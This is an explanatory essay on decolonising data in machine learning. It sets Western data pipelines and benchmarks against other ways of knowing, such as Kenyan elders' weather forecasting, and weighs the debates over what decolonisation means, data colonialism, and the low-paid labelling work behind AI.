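# Decolonising Data in Machine Learning: Western Data Practices and Other Ways of Knowing

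## The basic terms: training data, coloniality and ways of knowing

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program, called a model, learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The text, images or sound it learns from are its training data. Developers then test the model on evaluation data, or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most training and evaluation data come from a few rich countries and are written in a few languages. Decolonial scholars argue that this continues the colonial practice of taking resources from some peoples and ranking their knowledge below that of others. Decolonising data means trying to undo those patterns, though people use the phrase to mean several different things.

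In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would reach them. A research team had blended two AI weather models with the national weather service's historical rainfall observations, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests used to choose the models. The tests required a definition of the monsoon's arrival, which was roughly the start of the first five-day rainy spell typical of a place's wet season. They also required a ground truth, the answer that a dataset treats as correct, which came from rain gauges, and a baseline for comparison, which was the average onset date in past years.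 For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors in the core monsoon zone were around two days smaller than the baseline's.

On the eastern side of Mount Kenya, people ask their elders for weather forecasts. In *When the Emerald wood dove calls, the earth prepares to drink*, Warue, Mucheke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 81 people aged 65 and over about how they forecast. To them, swallows flying south from mid-September are a sign that the October rains are near, as are the red flowers of the coral tree and the soft call of the emerald wood dove after weeks of heat. Some elders go by their own aching joints or an unusual thirst. A farmer in Mbeere, in the dry lowlands, explained that the radio forecast covers the whole county, while people can use the birds and winds to forecast for their own village. Rural South Africans in *Indigenous early warning indicators for improving natural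 hazard predictions* likewise valued natural signs over radio or television alerts.

The gauge reading goes straight into a dataset because it is a number with a date and a location, and a program can score a forecast against it without human help. The elder's answer gets into the dataset only if somebody writes it down. Local knowledge has one small role in the Indian tests. Masiwal and colleagues remark that it often includes average onset dates, which are the baseline the models have to beat.

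None of this counts against the forecast, which picked up an unusual pause of almost three weeks in the 2025 monsoon. It also doesn't show that the dove is a reliable guide to the weather. Several elders said that the signs now mislead them, that trees flower and no rain follows, and that charcoal burners have cut down the acacias whose blossom people used to watch. Warue and colleagues did not check the signs against instruments, so the Kenyan forecast, unlike the Indian one, has no accuracy score, which does not mean it is inaccurate.

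### From web page to benchmark score

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people first collect and process in several steps. The first step is crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. People decide where the program starts, which sites it skips and whether it leaves out sites whose owners don't want to be included. It cannot copy speech that nobody has transcribed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people whose words are collected never agreed to it and do not know about it.

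A raw crawl is full of duplicates, menus and spam, so developers use pretraining filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents before training. A rule might drop pages with too few complete sentences. A classifier scores each page by its resemblance to example text that developers consider good, and the filter removes pages that score below a cut-off. Developers choose both the examples and the cut-off. Ziems and colleagues cite the definition of "quality" in such filters as an example of developers' values entering a model without anyone stating them.

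Developers then mix the surviving text, which is held in separate collections (web pages, books, computer code, encyclopedias), by setting how much of each to use in training. Suppose an encyclopedia has one billion words and a web collection has a hundred billion. If developers use each once, the encyclopedia makes up about 1 per cent of the total. If they choose to use the encyclopedia three times and only half of the web collection, they give a sentence from the encyclopedia six times the weight of one from the web, and the encyclopedia's share rises to 3 billion words in 53 billion, or nearly 6 per cent.

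During training, the model works through the mix in small pieces (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average penalty is low. Developers choose this objective, which does not measure whether a sentence is true. A false sentence that occurs a thousand times affects the model more than a true one that occurs once, and something that nobody wrote down has no effect.

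A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers pay people to compare its answers and train it further towards the ones those people prefer. These judgments are called "human preferences", but Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values the raters should apply. Some developers also have another model do part of the rating, following principles that people wrote.

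The last stage is benchmark testing, where someone chooses the questions, the ground truth and the scoring rule, much as the monsoon researchers did. Developers compare filters and data mixes by the benchmark scores of the resulting models, so a decision about what counts as a right answer can change which documents the next model is trained on.

### Colonialism and what outlasts it

In *On the Coloniality of Being*, the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres defines colonialism as a political and economic relation in which one people's sovereignty rests on the power of another nation. Ali (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, distinguishes it from colonisation, the narrower process of moving in and settling. By the 1930s, European colonies and former colonies covered 84.6 per cent of the world's land, a figure Ali takes from the literary scholar Ania Loomba. Most of this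 colonial rule has formally ended.

Coloniality refers to patterns of power, and of ranking knowledge, that outlast colonial rule. The term comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007), whose argument in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* starts with the conquest of the Americas. The conquerors sorted people into "races" and treated these categories as natural. Work and rank followed the same divisions. These divisions remained after independence, which is why, Quijano argues, the large majority of the world's exploited people still belong to the groups that colonisers had classed as inferior.

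The colonisers also took the knowledge they could use, especially in mining, agriculture and engineering, and repressed much of the rest. Above all, they repressed what Quijano calls "modes of knowing", the means by which people produced knowledge. They then taught their own methods selectively, to a few. Because those methods gave access to power, people began to want them, and the colonisers no longer needed constant force. Quijano thinks the damage was worst in Latin America, while in Asia the old high cultures survived in a subordinate position. African art lost its standing and became "exotic", raw material for Western artists.

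Quijano's argument rests on the claim that European thinkers pictured knowledge as a relation between a solitary knower and an object outside him. In the colonial world, Europeans took the role of knower, and everyone else became something to know about. Data can have the same imbalance, since a collection may hold a great deal of text about a people and almost none by them. Counting how often their name occurs would not reveal this.

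Maldonado-Torres distinguishes the coloniality of power (exploitation and domination) from the coloniality of knowledge (colonisation's effects on how knowledge is produced) and the coloniality of being (its effects on lived experience). Questions about data mostly concern the coloniality of knowledge. He says coloniality persists in books, in the criteria for academic performance and in common sense, and that modern people breathe it every day.

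If coloniality is everywhere, we learn little by finding it in a dataset. The concept is more useful when someone can trace how colonial rule shaped a particular dataset. In Kenya, British rule made English the language of government and higher schooling, and scholars there still publish in it. That is why Warue and her colleagues wrote their transcripts in English, though they held the interviews in Kimeru and Kiembu. Other imbalances may owe as much to the size of the American market or to where the internet first spread. Quijano leaves room for this, since he grants that coloniality is not the only way some peoples dominate others.

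### Four questions about a way of knowing

A way of knowing is a community's practice of acquiring, checking, holding and passing on knowledge. For any claim, we can ask how someone came to know it, how others check it, who holds it and with what rights and duties, and how it reaches the next person.

The Kenyan study is an example of a journal article. The researchers drew their claims from interviews of two to three hours, held between August and September 2024, and coded the transcripts line by line for recurring ideas. Two of them reviewed the codes together, and they also took findings back to the participants, a step called member checking. The published article has named authors, a permanent identifier and an anonymised dataset, so its holders are easy to find, but they have little say over who uses it. It spreads through reading and citation, so people on other continents can use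 it without having met anyone involved, and web crawlers can collect it.

The elders' forecasting works differently. They base a claim on decades of watching one place and on what earlier generations saw there. They check signs against each other. Blossom and itching noses count for more together, and restless cattle along with a turning wind count for more still. A bad season also counts as evidence, since the elders say that the signs have slipped. On who holds the knowledge, one elder told Warue and colleagues, "This knowledge is not mine; it belongs to the community." Of the 81 participants, 69 gave final approval for the use of their words, on condition that the researchers credit the community. The elders pass the knowledge on in proverbs, most of them tied to a task such as readying the hoes or spraying the coffee, but they complain that the young no longer look at the sky.

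In some communities, holding knowledge comes with much stricter rules. *Postcolonial Computing* (Irani, Vertesi and colleagues, 2010) describes a video call with a knowledge authority of the Yolngu, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia. A researcher suggested that she discuss a story, the Turtle dreaming, on camera. She knew the story well and was willing, but she was on her classificatory grandmother's land and had no authority to tell it there. She could have told it at her home settlement, where the mobile signal was poor. A text file of the story would not record where she had the right to tell it.

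Indigenous knowledge, which an Indigenous people holds under its own rules and often passes on by word of mouth, is thus not the opposite of science. Irani and her colleagues warn against that contrast, citing farmers in rural India whose idea of soil combines chemistry with an older theory of humours. Elders and meteorologists both make observations and revise their conclusions. The four questions reveal larger differences in who holds the knowledge and how it is shared, though they do not establish whether a given claim is true. A data pipeline handles these differences worst because it is built to copy text from anywhere to anywhere.

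### What "Western" picks out

"Western" here means belonging to the institutions, languages and intellectual habits of Europe and its settler societies, such as the United States and Australia. Quijano argues that Europeans came to think of themselves as "the West" while they were colonising others, and that they saw the differences between themselves and those they colonised as differences of rank.

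"Western" is still a rough label, and it does not correspond to a place on a map. The government of British India founded the India Meteorological Department in 1875, but Indians have run it since independence, and its rain gauge records now help Indian farmers decide when to plant. Those records are partly Western in origin, but not in ownership or use. People are also hard to classify. When a company sent one of Irani's co-authors to study "national cultures" among immigrants in an American town, she met families who called themselves American in some settings and foreign in others. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, caution that talk of "West and the rest" can oversimplify the lives it is supposed to describe.

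In the later *Outline of Ten Theses on Coloniality and Decoloniality*, Maldonado-Torres holds that Western modernity as a whole was a colonial project but denies that everything it produced is a colonial artefact. Quijano wanted to free knowledge from its ties to colonial power, and doubted that simply negating every European category would do this. He objected to treating one people's outlook as universal reason.

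### From postcolonial computing to AI

These ideas reached computing through design. In 2010 Irani and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", the view that all design, even design that seems general, has a cultural location and involves power. In one of their cases, a health charity wanted to test household water filters on poor Indian villagers who drank from dirty rivers. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres but found people who were either content with their water or worried about its fluoride, which the filters did not remove. The charity kept to its filters. In *Postcolonial Computing* (2012), Philip, Irani and Dourish extended this work, arguing that postcolonial studies of science could raise new questions as well as answer old ones. In 2016 Ali criticised postcolonial computing as too mild and for not addressing race or reparations. He called for a "decolonial computing"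 that would at least require researchers to consider who they are and where they stand in the world when they build or theorise, and to design with and for people at its margins. He was not sure that this was attainable, and in a 2020 talk, *Decolonising Computing?*, he said the question mark expressed his ambivalence. That same year Mohamed and colleagues, two of them at the AI company DeepMind, applied both postcolonial and decolonial computing to AI. They built on existing theories of data colonialism, the thesis that taking data from human life for profit continues colonial appropriation, and asked how algorithms affect the distribution of resources and the labour market. By 2024 a chapter in a handbook of public policy, *Decolonial critique in AI policy-making and policy analysis*, had applied the approach to the state as well as to companies.

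## What decolonising data can mean, and the dispute over the word

Mohamed and colleagues, who applied decolonial thought to AI, distinguish two kinds of decolonisation. Territorial decolonisation ends one country's rule over another. Structural decolonisation, the only kind their paper deals with, tries to undo the coloniality that remains afterwards. They describe three views of structural decolonisation, which they call decentring, additive-inclusive and engagement. Many Indigenous scholars use the word in a fourth, more material sense, to mean the return of land, resources and control.

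A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A language has 50,000 speakers, most of them in farming villages around one market town. A university and a software company want to record 500 hours of speech, pay people to transcribe it, and train a speech recogniser (a model that turns speech into text) for the district clinic's telephone line. Missionaries devised the official spelling a century ago, but many people spell words the way they say them. Young speakers mix in English. Only initiated adults may hear certain songs.

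### Four senses and one speech dataset

On the decentring view, people stop imitating the West and build their knowledge around their own history, problems and solutions. One model is the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted to replace English as the unquestioned language of teaching. A team that took this view would begin by asking what the speakers want to do with their language, rather than by building a speech recogniser. The answer might have nothing to do with software. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) recalls an Australian government meeting on digital tools for Indigenous languages, where a young Anaiwan man, Callum Clayton-Dixon, told the audience to put "on land" before "online". He said people revive a language by reconnecting with each other and with their country. If our 50,000 speakers did want recordings, they would choose the topics and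 the spelling themselves. The work would be done once they, rather than visiting engineers, set the tasks and the standards for judging the result.

The additive-inclusive view keeps existing methods and adds others, provided that people value the additions in their own right and make room for new ways of producing knowledge. Here the team still builds the recogniser but changes how it measures errors. Engineers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If a ten-word transcript uses the official spelling and the model writes three of the words in the local spelling, the error rate is 30 per cent, even though the model recognised every word correctly. An additive team would accept both spellings. If the language had tones, the team would also count tone mistakes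 separately, as Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* for languages such as Yoruba, where a change of pitch can change the word. The team could call the job finished when the clinic line worked about as well in this language as in English and other developers had adopted the new measures.

In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird (2024) doubts that most languages need such an addition. Bird counts about 500 of the world's 7,000 languages as institutional and describes the other 6,500 as oral vernaculars, whose speakers use a separate "contact language" with outsiders. Bird argues that speech recognition and machine translation belong with the contact languages. If the clinic's nurses and callers already talk to each other in one, they don't need the new recogniser.

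On the engagement view, people examine science from the position of those it tends to leave out, asking where its knowledge comes from and whose interests it serves. These questions can change the engineering. Bird describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations, pretending that nothing else was known about the language. The scientist had no use for the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, and did not need to talk to any speakers. In our case, the team would ask who wanted a clinic line, whether it had recorded farmers with a poor phone signal, and what happens when the machine gets a caller's words wrong.

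Cunningham and colleagues turned questions of this kind into an audit. Fluent speakers of each variety and a technical evaluator look for three kinds of failure, and a local expert joins them where mistakes could do serious damage. Misrecognition means wrong or missing words. Misalignment means right words with the wrong sense, as when a Twi phrase that Ghanaians can use as praise becomes an insult if translated literally. Mistrust shows when people abandon or avoid the system. If the evaluators disagree, community members decide and record their reasons. In the engagement view, the work continues after an audit would end, because every new use of the recordings raises the same questions again.

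Return, the simplest of the four to state, means that the university and the company hand over the recordings, the right to license them and at least a share of any income. Campaigners for Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, want this kind of control. Cunningham and colleagues ask for some of this control, including a right to withdraw recordings and a say over later uses. They also want communities to be able to keep some speech out of the system altogether, which they call "productive non-recognition". The initiates' songs would be an obvious candidate. Anyone can check whether the handover has happened by asking who can delete a file. The handover does not, however, give back any land that settlers took from the speakers.

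The additive and return views conflict over how to release the data. The team would publish the recordings under an open licence, so that any developer could train on them, if it wanted the language in as many products as possible. But if the speakers have control, they may refuse, or agree and later change their minds. By then a company may have trained a model on the recordings, and deleting the files from an archive does not remove what the model learned from them. Because the team cannot promise both open access and full withdrawal, it has to agree on the terms with the speakers before recording anyone. The speakers may reasonably prefer a closed dataset, even if it means a worse recogniser.

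Decentring and engagement can also conflict. A team trying to move away from English might discard young people's mixed speech, producing a dataset of their own language that excludes the way they talk. Bird notes that outside scholars often champion a pure ancestral language even where this is counterproductive.

### What the three tactics tell a dataset builder

Mohamed and colleagues also propose three tactics, which they caution are not a conclusive method. One is critical technical practice, an idea from Philip Agre's work in the 1990s, which combines building AI systems with criticising the assumptions inside them. The people building the system do the criticism themselves as they work, instead of leaving it to an impact assessment afterwards. For the speech team, this means treating the spelling rules, or the cut-off for a "clean" recording, as decisions with consequences, and arguing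 about them while they can still be changed. The advice is sound, but it doesn't settle which spelling the team should use.

Reverse tutelage is based on the historical claim that people at the centre of an empire often learned from those they ruled. The tactic is to do so deliberately, through dialogue, documentation and shared design. Documentation is the most concrete of these. A datasheet is a written summary of what a dataset does and does not contain, and later users could learn from it that, say, four in five voices come from the market town. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a program that scored online comments for toxicity. People affected by the program exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. Reverse tutelage is the closest of the three tactics to instructions that a dataset builder could follow, but an accurate datasheet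 may still record that nobody consulted the villagers.

The last tactic is to renew "affective and political communities". Developers should replace benevolence with solidarity, and support grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning organisation in Africa. The discussion extends to friendship and political love, which offers little practical help to someone working with audio files. The tactic matters more after release, when somebody has to be able to challenge what the clinic or the company does with the recogniser. A speakers' association, if there is one, could still do that if the project team disbands when its grant runs out.

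None of the tactics settles the argument over open release, because they cover whom the team should listen to and what it should question, but not who makes the final decision.

### Land or metaphor

Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, would reject most of these senses. They were writing about education in the United States, where they often heard calls to "decolonize our schools" from speakers who never mentioned Indigenous peoples. They argue that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life, including, in a settler country, "all of the land, and not just symbolically". In their view, it differs from civil rights and social justice and may conflict with them, because distributing a settler country's wealth more fairly would still mean sharing out what settlers took.

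Tuck and Yang think loose use of the word does harm because it lets settlers feel they have dealt with their guilt while they keep the land. They call such manoeuvres "settler moves to innocence". One is colonial equivocation, in which people describe every oppressed group as colonised. Tuck and Yang say that "We are all colonized" may be true but implies that none of us are settlers. To them, even including Indigenous peoples in someone else's list of causes is a form of enclosure.

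Much writing about AI fails this test. Zimeta (2023), in *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, objects to data gaps, Western bias and extractive business models because they perpetuate historic harms, but also because they limit how effective AI can be. Making AI more effective may be an excellent reason to improve a dataset, but it has nothing to do with land. Distinguishing territorial from structural decolonisation doesn't answer Tuck and Yang's objection, because they oppose widening the word in this way.

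A better reply comes from Tuck and Yang's own article. They distinguish settler colonialism, in which the colonisers stay, from external colonialism, in which they take goods and labour to enrich themselves elsewhere. They say decolonisation takes a different form in each, and that under external colonialism it could involve seizing imperial wealth. So it matters where our 50,000 speakers live. In Ghana, a demand for the recordings and the profits from them fits this second form, if data count as imperial wealth. In Australia or the United States, a university that returns the recordings but stays on the land would do better to describe this as returning recordings, because it has not decolonised anything in Tuck and Yang's sense.

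### Borrowed ideas and local hierarchies

Táíwò (2022), in *Against Decolonisation*, also wants to narrow the word, but for a very different reason. The Nigerian philosopher accepts "decolonisation1", in which a colony wins self-government, but rejects "decolonisation2", the demand that a former colony give up every idea, institution or practice with the slightest trace of the colonial past. Táíwò argues that people who make this demand deny the agency of Africans who made foreign things their own. For example, King Sunny Ade's band plays Jùjú, a Yorùbá genre built around instruments from abroad, and Táíwò challenges decolonisers to explain what decolonising it would involve. Táíwò makes a similar point about English in an interview, Fair Observer's *High Time for Africans to Reclaim Their Agency*, asking why Indians win praise for adapting the language while Africans who do so get treated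 as minions.

Táíwò is not defending colonial language policy. Táíwò remembers a week at school in Ìbàdàn when students came to stay from Cotonou, in what is now Benin. The hosts practised their French and the visitors their English, and they discovered only on the last evening that most of them were Yorùbá and could have been speaking that language together all along. After that experience, Táíwò would hardly object to a Yorùbá speech dataset, but would object to a team throwing out recordings because the speakers had used English words.

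Táíwò also asks scholars to specify how colonialism enters an explanation in each case, and why that explanation is better than the alternatives. A dataset team can use this rule. There may be few recordings of our invented language because colonial schools punished children for speaking it, or because 50,000 customers are too few to interest a software company. If the schools are the cause, older people may be ashamed to be recorded, and the team will need time and trust. If the small market is the cause, a subsidy might be enough.

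Two reviewers think Táíwò criticised the wrong people. Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, points out that the book's main target, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, never rejected an idea for being foreign. Wiredu wanted Africans to identify the concepts that colonial rule had imposed, compare them with the ones they had displaced, and choose between them on "independent grounds". Nyamnjoh (2024), in *Against Decolonization*, grants that decolonisation2 exists but argues that intellectual decolonisation includes more than that. Both reviewers find decolonisation2 in the Latin American "decoloniality" school and its African followers. Even that school doesn't fit the description perfectly, since Quijano had doubts about simply negating European categories.

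Wiredu's approach would help the speech team with its spelling problem. Missionaries invented the official spelling and not the local one, but that doesn't settle which is right. The team could ask people to read aloud from both and see which they read faster and with fewer mistakes.

Táíwò's objection is strongest against the decentring view, because somebody has to say what the centre is. Colonial officials in much of Africa ruled through chiefs, and froze old customs or made up new ones to support the chiefs' authority. Táíwò calls this "sociocryonics", which Hull singles out as one of the book's best ideas. Our speech team would do something similar if it recorded only what the chief's household considers proper speech.

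Colonisers did not create every injustice. In his first chapter, *What, After All, Is Decolonisation?*, Táíwò (2022) lists child marriage, caste systems and oppressive chiefs among the things Africans need to fight that did not originate in colonialism. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a paper about bias in AI image generators, makes the same argument for India. Caste discrimination is older than British rule, and the paper warns that Brahmanical groups, who uphold the traditional supremacy of the priestly caste, now use decolonial arguments to impose their view of the world, including through law. It proposes combining decolonial thinking with the anti-caste thinking of Dalits, the people the caste system ranks lowest.

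Mohamed and colleagues saw part of this danger in 2020. Besides their warning about "West and the rest", they caution against grand historical narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed, and they recommend adding economic analysis and history to decolonial theory. If the leaders of our market town declare that the villagers' dialect is not the real language, a team that sees only outsiders and a community will accept this.

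### Whether the word adds anything

Shakir Mohamed, first author on the 2020 paper, was ambivalent about the idea in 2018. He observed that AI researchers were already working on fairness, accountability and transparency, which raise many of the same questions, and he wondered what the word added. He worried that people used it as political symbolism or as a substitute for the slower work of changing institutions, and he wanted them to say more precisely what they were trying to achieve.

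The later paper contains material for an answer. A fairness test usually compares how well a system works for different groups. If our recogniser gets 30 per cent of women's words wrong and 20 per cent of men's, the team records more women. Such a comparison would not have caught Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy. According to Mohamed and colleagues, it developed and tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, intending to use them later in American and British elections. They connect this with the British empire's use of its colonies as laboratories for new medical and scientific practices. Someone who knows that history is more likely to ask why a company chose to test its product in a particular country.

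But people can ask that without talking about decolonisation, and critics of "ethics dumping" (exporting research practices that would be unacceptable at home) already do. So Mohamed's earlier doubt still has some force. The word is worth using when the colonial history changes what a team does, as it would if older speakers had learned at school to be ashamed of their language. When the history changes nothing, it is better to ask who owns the recordings than whether the dataset is decolonised.

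Rachel Adams, a South African researcher, went further in 2021 and asked whether AI can be decolonised at all. Adams argued that AI ethics is itself a colonial way of reasoning and that AI divides people along racial lines, as colonial rule did. If so, a more representative dataset may only help AI divide people more accurately. In a talk the next year, summarised in Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022), Adams described calls to decolonise AI as a response to what European empires left behind and to injustices in the AI industry that reflect racial inequality and settler dispossession. EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025) discusses Adams's later book and concludes from it that AI will entrench these patterns if it stays on its current course, which leaves open whether that course could change.

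Others are less pessimistic about the technology. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how online platforms rank colonial content, holds that decolonial computing need not reject existing technologies and can draw on both Indigenous and Western knowledge. Mohamed and colleagues hope for "creole technologies", which people adapt to local uses their inventors did not intend. Táíwò's Jùjú guitarists did much the same. Our 50,000 speakers could own their recordings and run a recogniser on chips and code from California. If Adams is right about what AI is, this would not make AI as a whole less colonial, but the speakers would have a tool they could switch off.

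### When a company adopts the word

A company can also adopt the language of decolonisation without changing anything. Cunningham and colleagues warn of "community-washing", and of projects that invite people to participate but give them no right to withdraw their data and no share in the benefits. Mohamed and colleagues write of "predatory inclusion". *Empire Amplifier* describes similar problems in academic research, when scholars turn a community's knowledge into a publication without looking into the participants' concerns or telling them the results.

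In our case, the company might hold a workshop in the market town, appoint three speakers as advisers and announce a decolonised dataset, while keeping the recordings and every right to them. It could defend that description under the looser senses of the word, because it added a language and consulted speakers. Returning the recordings and the rights to them would be harder to fake. Speakers could test whether the company had done so by asking it to delete one recording and postpone one release, and seeing whether it did.

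## The argument that collecting data repeats colonial extraction

The 50,000 speakers in our invented case would at least know that someone was recording them. Companies also collect data from people who are busy with something else, such as driving to work or watching a film. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call this data colonialism. They put forward the thesis in *Data colonialism* (2018), expanded it in the book *The Costs of Connection* (2019), and retold it for general readers in *Data grab* (2024).

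Couldry and Mejias's argument has three premises. First, colonialism was at its core the taking of resources that the takers treated as free. Second, companies now take data from human life in the same way and justify it in similar terms. Third, a practice that serves the same function as the old colonialism, and grows out of the same history, is itself colonialism even if it looks different. The geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues used the phrase "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016, but Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, insist that they are naming "an actual reality".

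Their critics mostly accept that companies take a great deal of data and profit from it. They disagree about what makes the taking colonial.

### Taking what is "just there"

Before someone starts using a running app, nobody else has a record of their morning run. Afterwards, the phone logs the route, speed and pulse, and the company stores the log, combines it with millions of others and uses the result to sell advertising or training plans. Couldry and Mejias call the arrangement between runner and company a "data relation", and expect such relations to become as ordinary as employment. Their list of data collectors goes far beyond social media and includes device makers, data brokers, taxi and streaming services, and firms that use data to manage their own deliveries and staff.

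This is why they dislike the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil was underground before anyone drilled for it, but the log of the run did not exist until a company arranged for the runner to produce it. They argue that the slogan makes collection look natural, as if the data had been "just there".

In January 2019, a day after being fined for privacy violations, Google compared data to sunlight. Couldry and Mejias call this comparison an illusion, but it points to a weakness in their own comparison of data to land. A family that loses a field can no longer farm it, but a storyteller whose words are copied by a crawler can still tell the story. The storyteller loses control over the copy and any share of the money it earns. This is a different kind of loss from eviction, though it can be serious, and for a secret song control may be all that matters.

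The justifications for colonial conquest and data collection are more alike. Couldry and Mejias take the colonial one from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended the European conquests. Schmitt admitted that Europeans had seized the Americas outside existing law, but held that the seizure created a new legal order. He thought their title rested on superior knowledge, so a scientific survey of an unknown land gave the surveyor's ruler a claim to it. Couldry and Mejias see a parallel in the belief that only large-scale computing can turn the traces of ordinary life into knowledge, which seems to entitle whoever owns the computers to collect those traces. In a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton of the *LSE Review of Books*, they said people are told that data is abundant, ownerless and in need of refining by advanced technology.

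People who justify collecting data by their ability to process it are serving their own interests, but they can still be partly right. Researchers did need computers to turn Indian rainfall records into a monsoon forecast, and farmers gained from it. But the colonial comparison is a good one here, because being able to process data does not give anyone a right to it, just as being able to map Peru did not give Spain a right to Peru.

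### Data-centred knowledge and the people who prepare it

Ricaurte (2019), in *Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência*, is more concerned with the kind of knowledge that data collection promotes. Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, identifies three assumptions behind it: that data reflect reality, that analysing data gives the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. Few statisticians would defend the first assumption without qualification, but organisations can still act on it. A clinic does so when it plans its services from its appointment records and overlooks everyone who never made an appointment. Ricaurte argues that once governments and companies work like this, people who refuse to generate data are excluded. She regards this as a violent imposition because it denies other ways of living and knowing.

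Activists also use data against exclusion. Segura and Waisbord (2019), in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, cite actions against gender-based violence in Mexico, which Ricaurte discusses, as a case of people documenting what powerful groups hide or distort. These campaigners need their records to be at least roughly accurate. So Ricaurte can hardly object to counting itself, and she proposes other ways of working with data that would respect cultural diversity and the environment. Her argument makes most sense as a criticism of who decides what to count, and of what happens to people who are left with no other way to be heard.

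The argument also covers data labelling. Quijano wrote of a "colonial matrix of power", meaning simultaneous control over the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. In the colonial economy, wages went mainly to whites, while others worked as slaves or serfs. Scholars who apply the matrix to AI see a related division of labour today, in which engineers in rich countries have secure, well-paid jobs and people in poorer countries label data for low pay. They connect this division to control over knowledge, arguing that when a company presents its model as a neutral, general intelligence, customers don't see the labellers whose judgments went into it.

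The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in 2023 that Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, employed Kenyans to label text for OpenAI so that ChatGPT would produce less harmful content. In nine-hour shifts they read descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide, and some reported that the work had scarred them mentally. They earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The gap may be smaller if the minimum is a pre-tax figure. Sama claimed to have lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty.

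These workers had contracts, but most people on large labelling platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are independent contractors who earn a fixed sum per task. The largest groups outside the United States live in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines. Mohamed and colleagues write that prisoners do the labelling in extreme cases, but they acknowledge that labelling work can also bring economic development and flexible hours.

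Low pay in a poor country is not in itself evidence of coloniality, since any company looking for cheap labour would produce the same pattern. Táíwò would ask what colonialism adds to that explanation. Labelling English text requires people who read English well, and many Kenyans do because of British rule, so the colonial past helps to explain why the work could go to Nairobi. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that colonial history also affects pay and conditions, because it shaped how countries regulate labour and enforce the rules. That claim would need evidence specific to Kenya.

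### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Mohamed and colleagues include labelling in a wider scheme, algorithmic coloniality, which covers both how companies obtain data and what algorithms do to people. Its first category, algorithmic oppression, is the use of automated systems to extend one group's unjust power over another. American police, for example, have used crime-prediction software trained on records that reflect discriminatory policing. If officers patrol a Black neighbourhood more heavily than a white one, they will record more crime there, and a model trained on those records will direct them back to that neighbourhood.

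Algorithmic exploitation means taking unfair advantage of people for the benefit of the industries around algorithmic systems. It includes badly paid labelling and testing new software on people with little protection. The New Zealand government, for instance, initially aimed its predictive models for child-welfare interventions at Māori, who have long experienced institutional racism.

Algorithmic dispossession happens when regulatory policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a few. An example is the Osaka Track, an international declaration on data flows. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign it at the 2019 G20 summit because they did not think it represented their interests.

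The cases don't fit their categories equally well. A welfare ministry is not an industry, and its programme could just as easily count as oppression. The Osaka example is about unequal influence over international rules, and it doesn't show that the three countries lost a right or an asset by staying out. The policing case involves a clearer harm, and Mohamed and colleagues can connect it to a history of racist expropriation. But the same feedback could harm any group that the police already watch closely, so the history better explains why the software harms Black Americans in particular than how it works.

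### Violence, settlement and race

Segura and Waisbord, who study media movements in Latin America, accept most of the criticisms of the data industry. They object to the word "colonialism" because they think colonialism is inseparable from violence. Social media companies operate through terms of service rather than the armies and slavery the Spanish used.

Couldry and Mejias had compared those terms to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous people, often in a language their listeners did not understand. It ordered them to submit to the Crown and the Church or face war and enslavement. In both cases, one side announces conditions that the other cannot negotiate and may not understand. Segura and Waisbord think this stretches the comparison too far, and they have a point. A person who declines the terms of service loses the use of an app or, in the cases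 that worry Ricaurte, access to work or public services, neither of which is the same as enslavement.

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, agree that physical violence plays a smaller part today, but reply that colonisers always used various methods, and that law and "scientific" data collection came to replace open force. In their view, a few people claimed the whole world's resources throughout, and defended that claim as universal reason.

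This reply fits the later years of colonial rule better than its beginnings. Colonial courts and censuses came after conquest and were backed by soldiers. Couldry and Mejias say that data collection needs less violence because it builds on social relations that capitalism has established over two centuries. That makes it seem like a late result of colonialism. To call it a *new* colonialism, they have to drop conquest from the definition, which Segura and Waisbord refuse to do.

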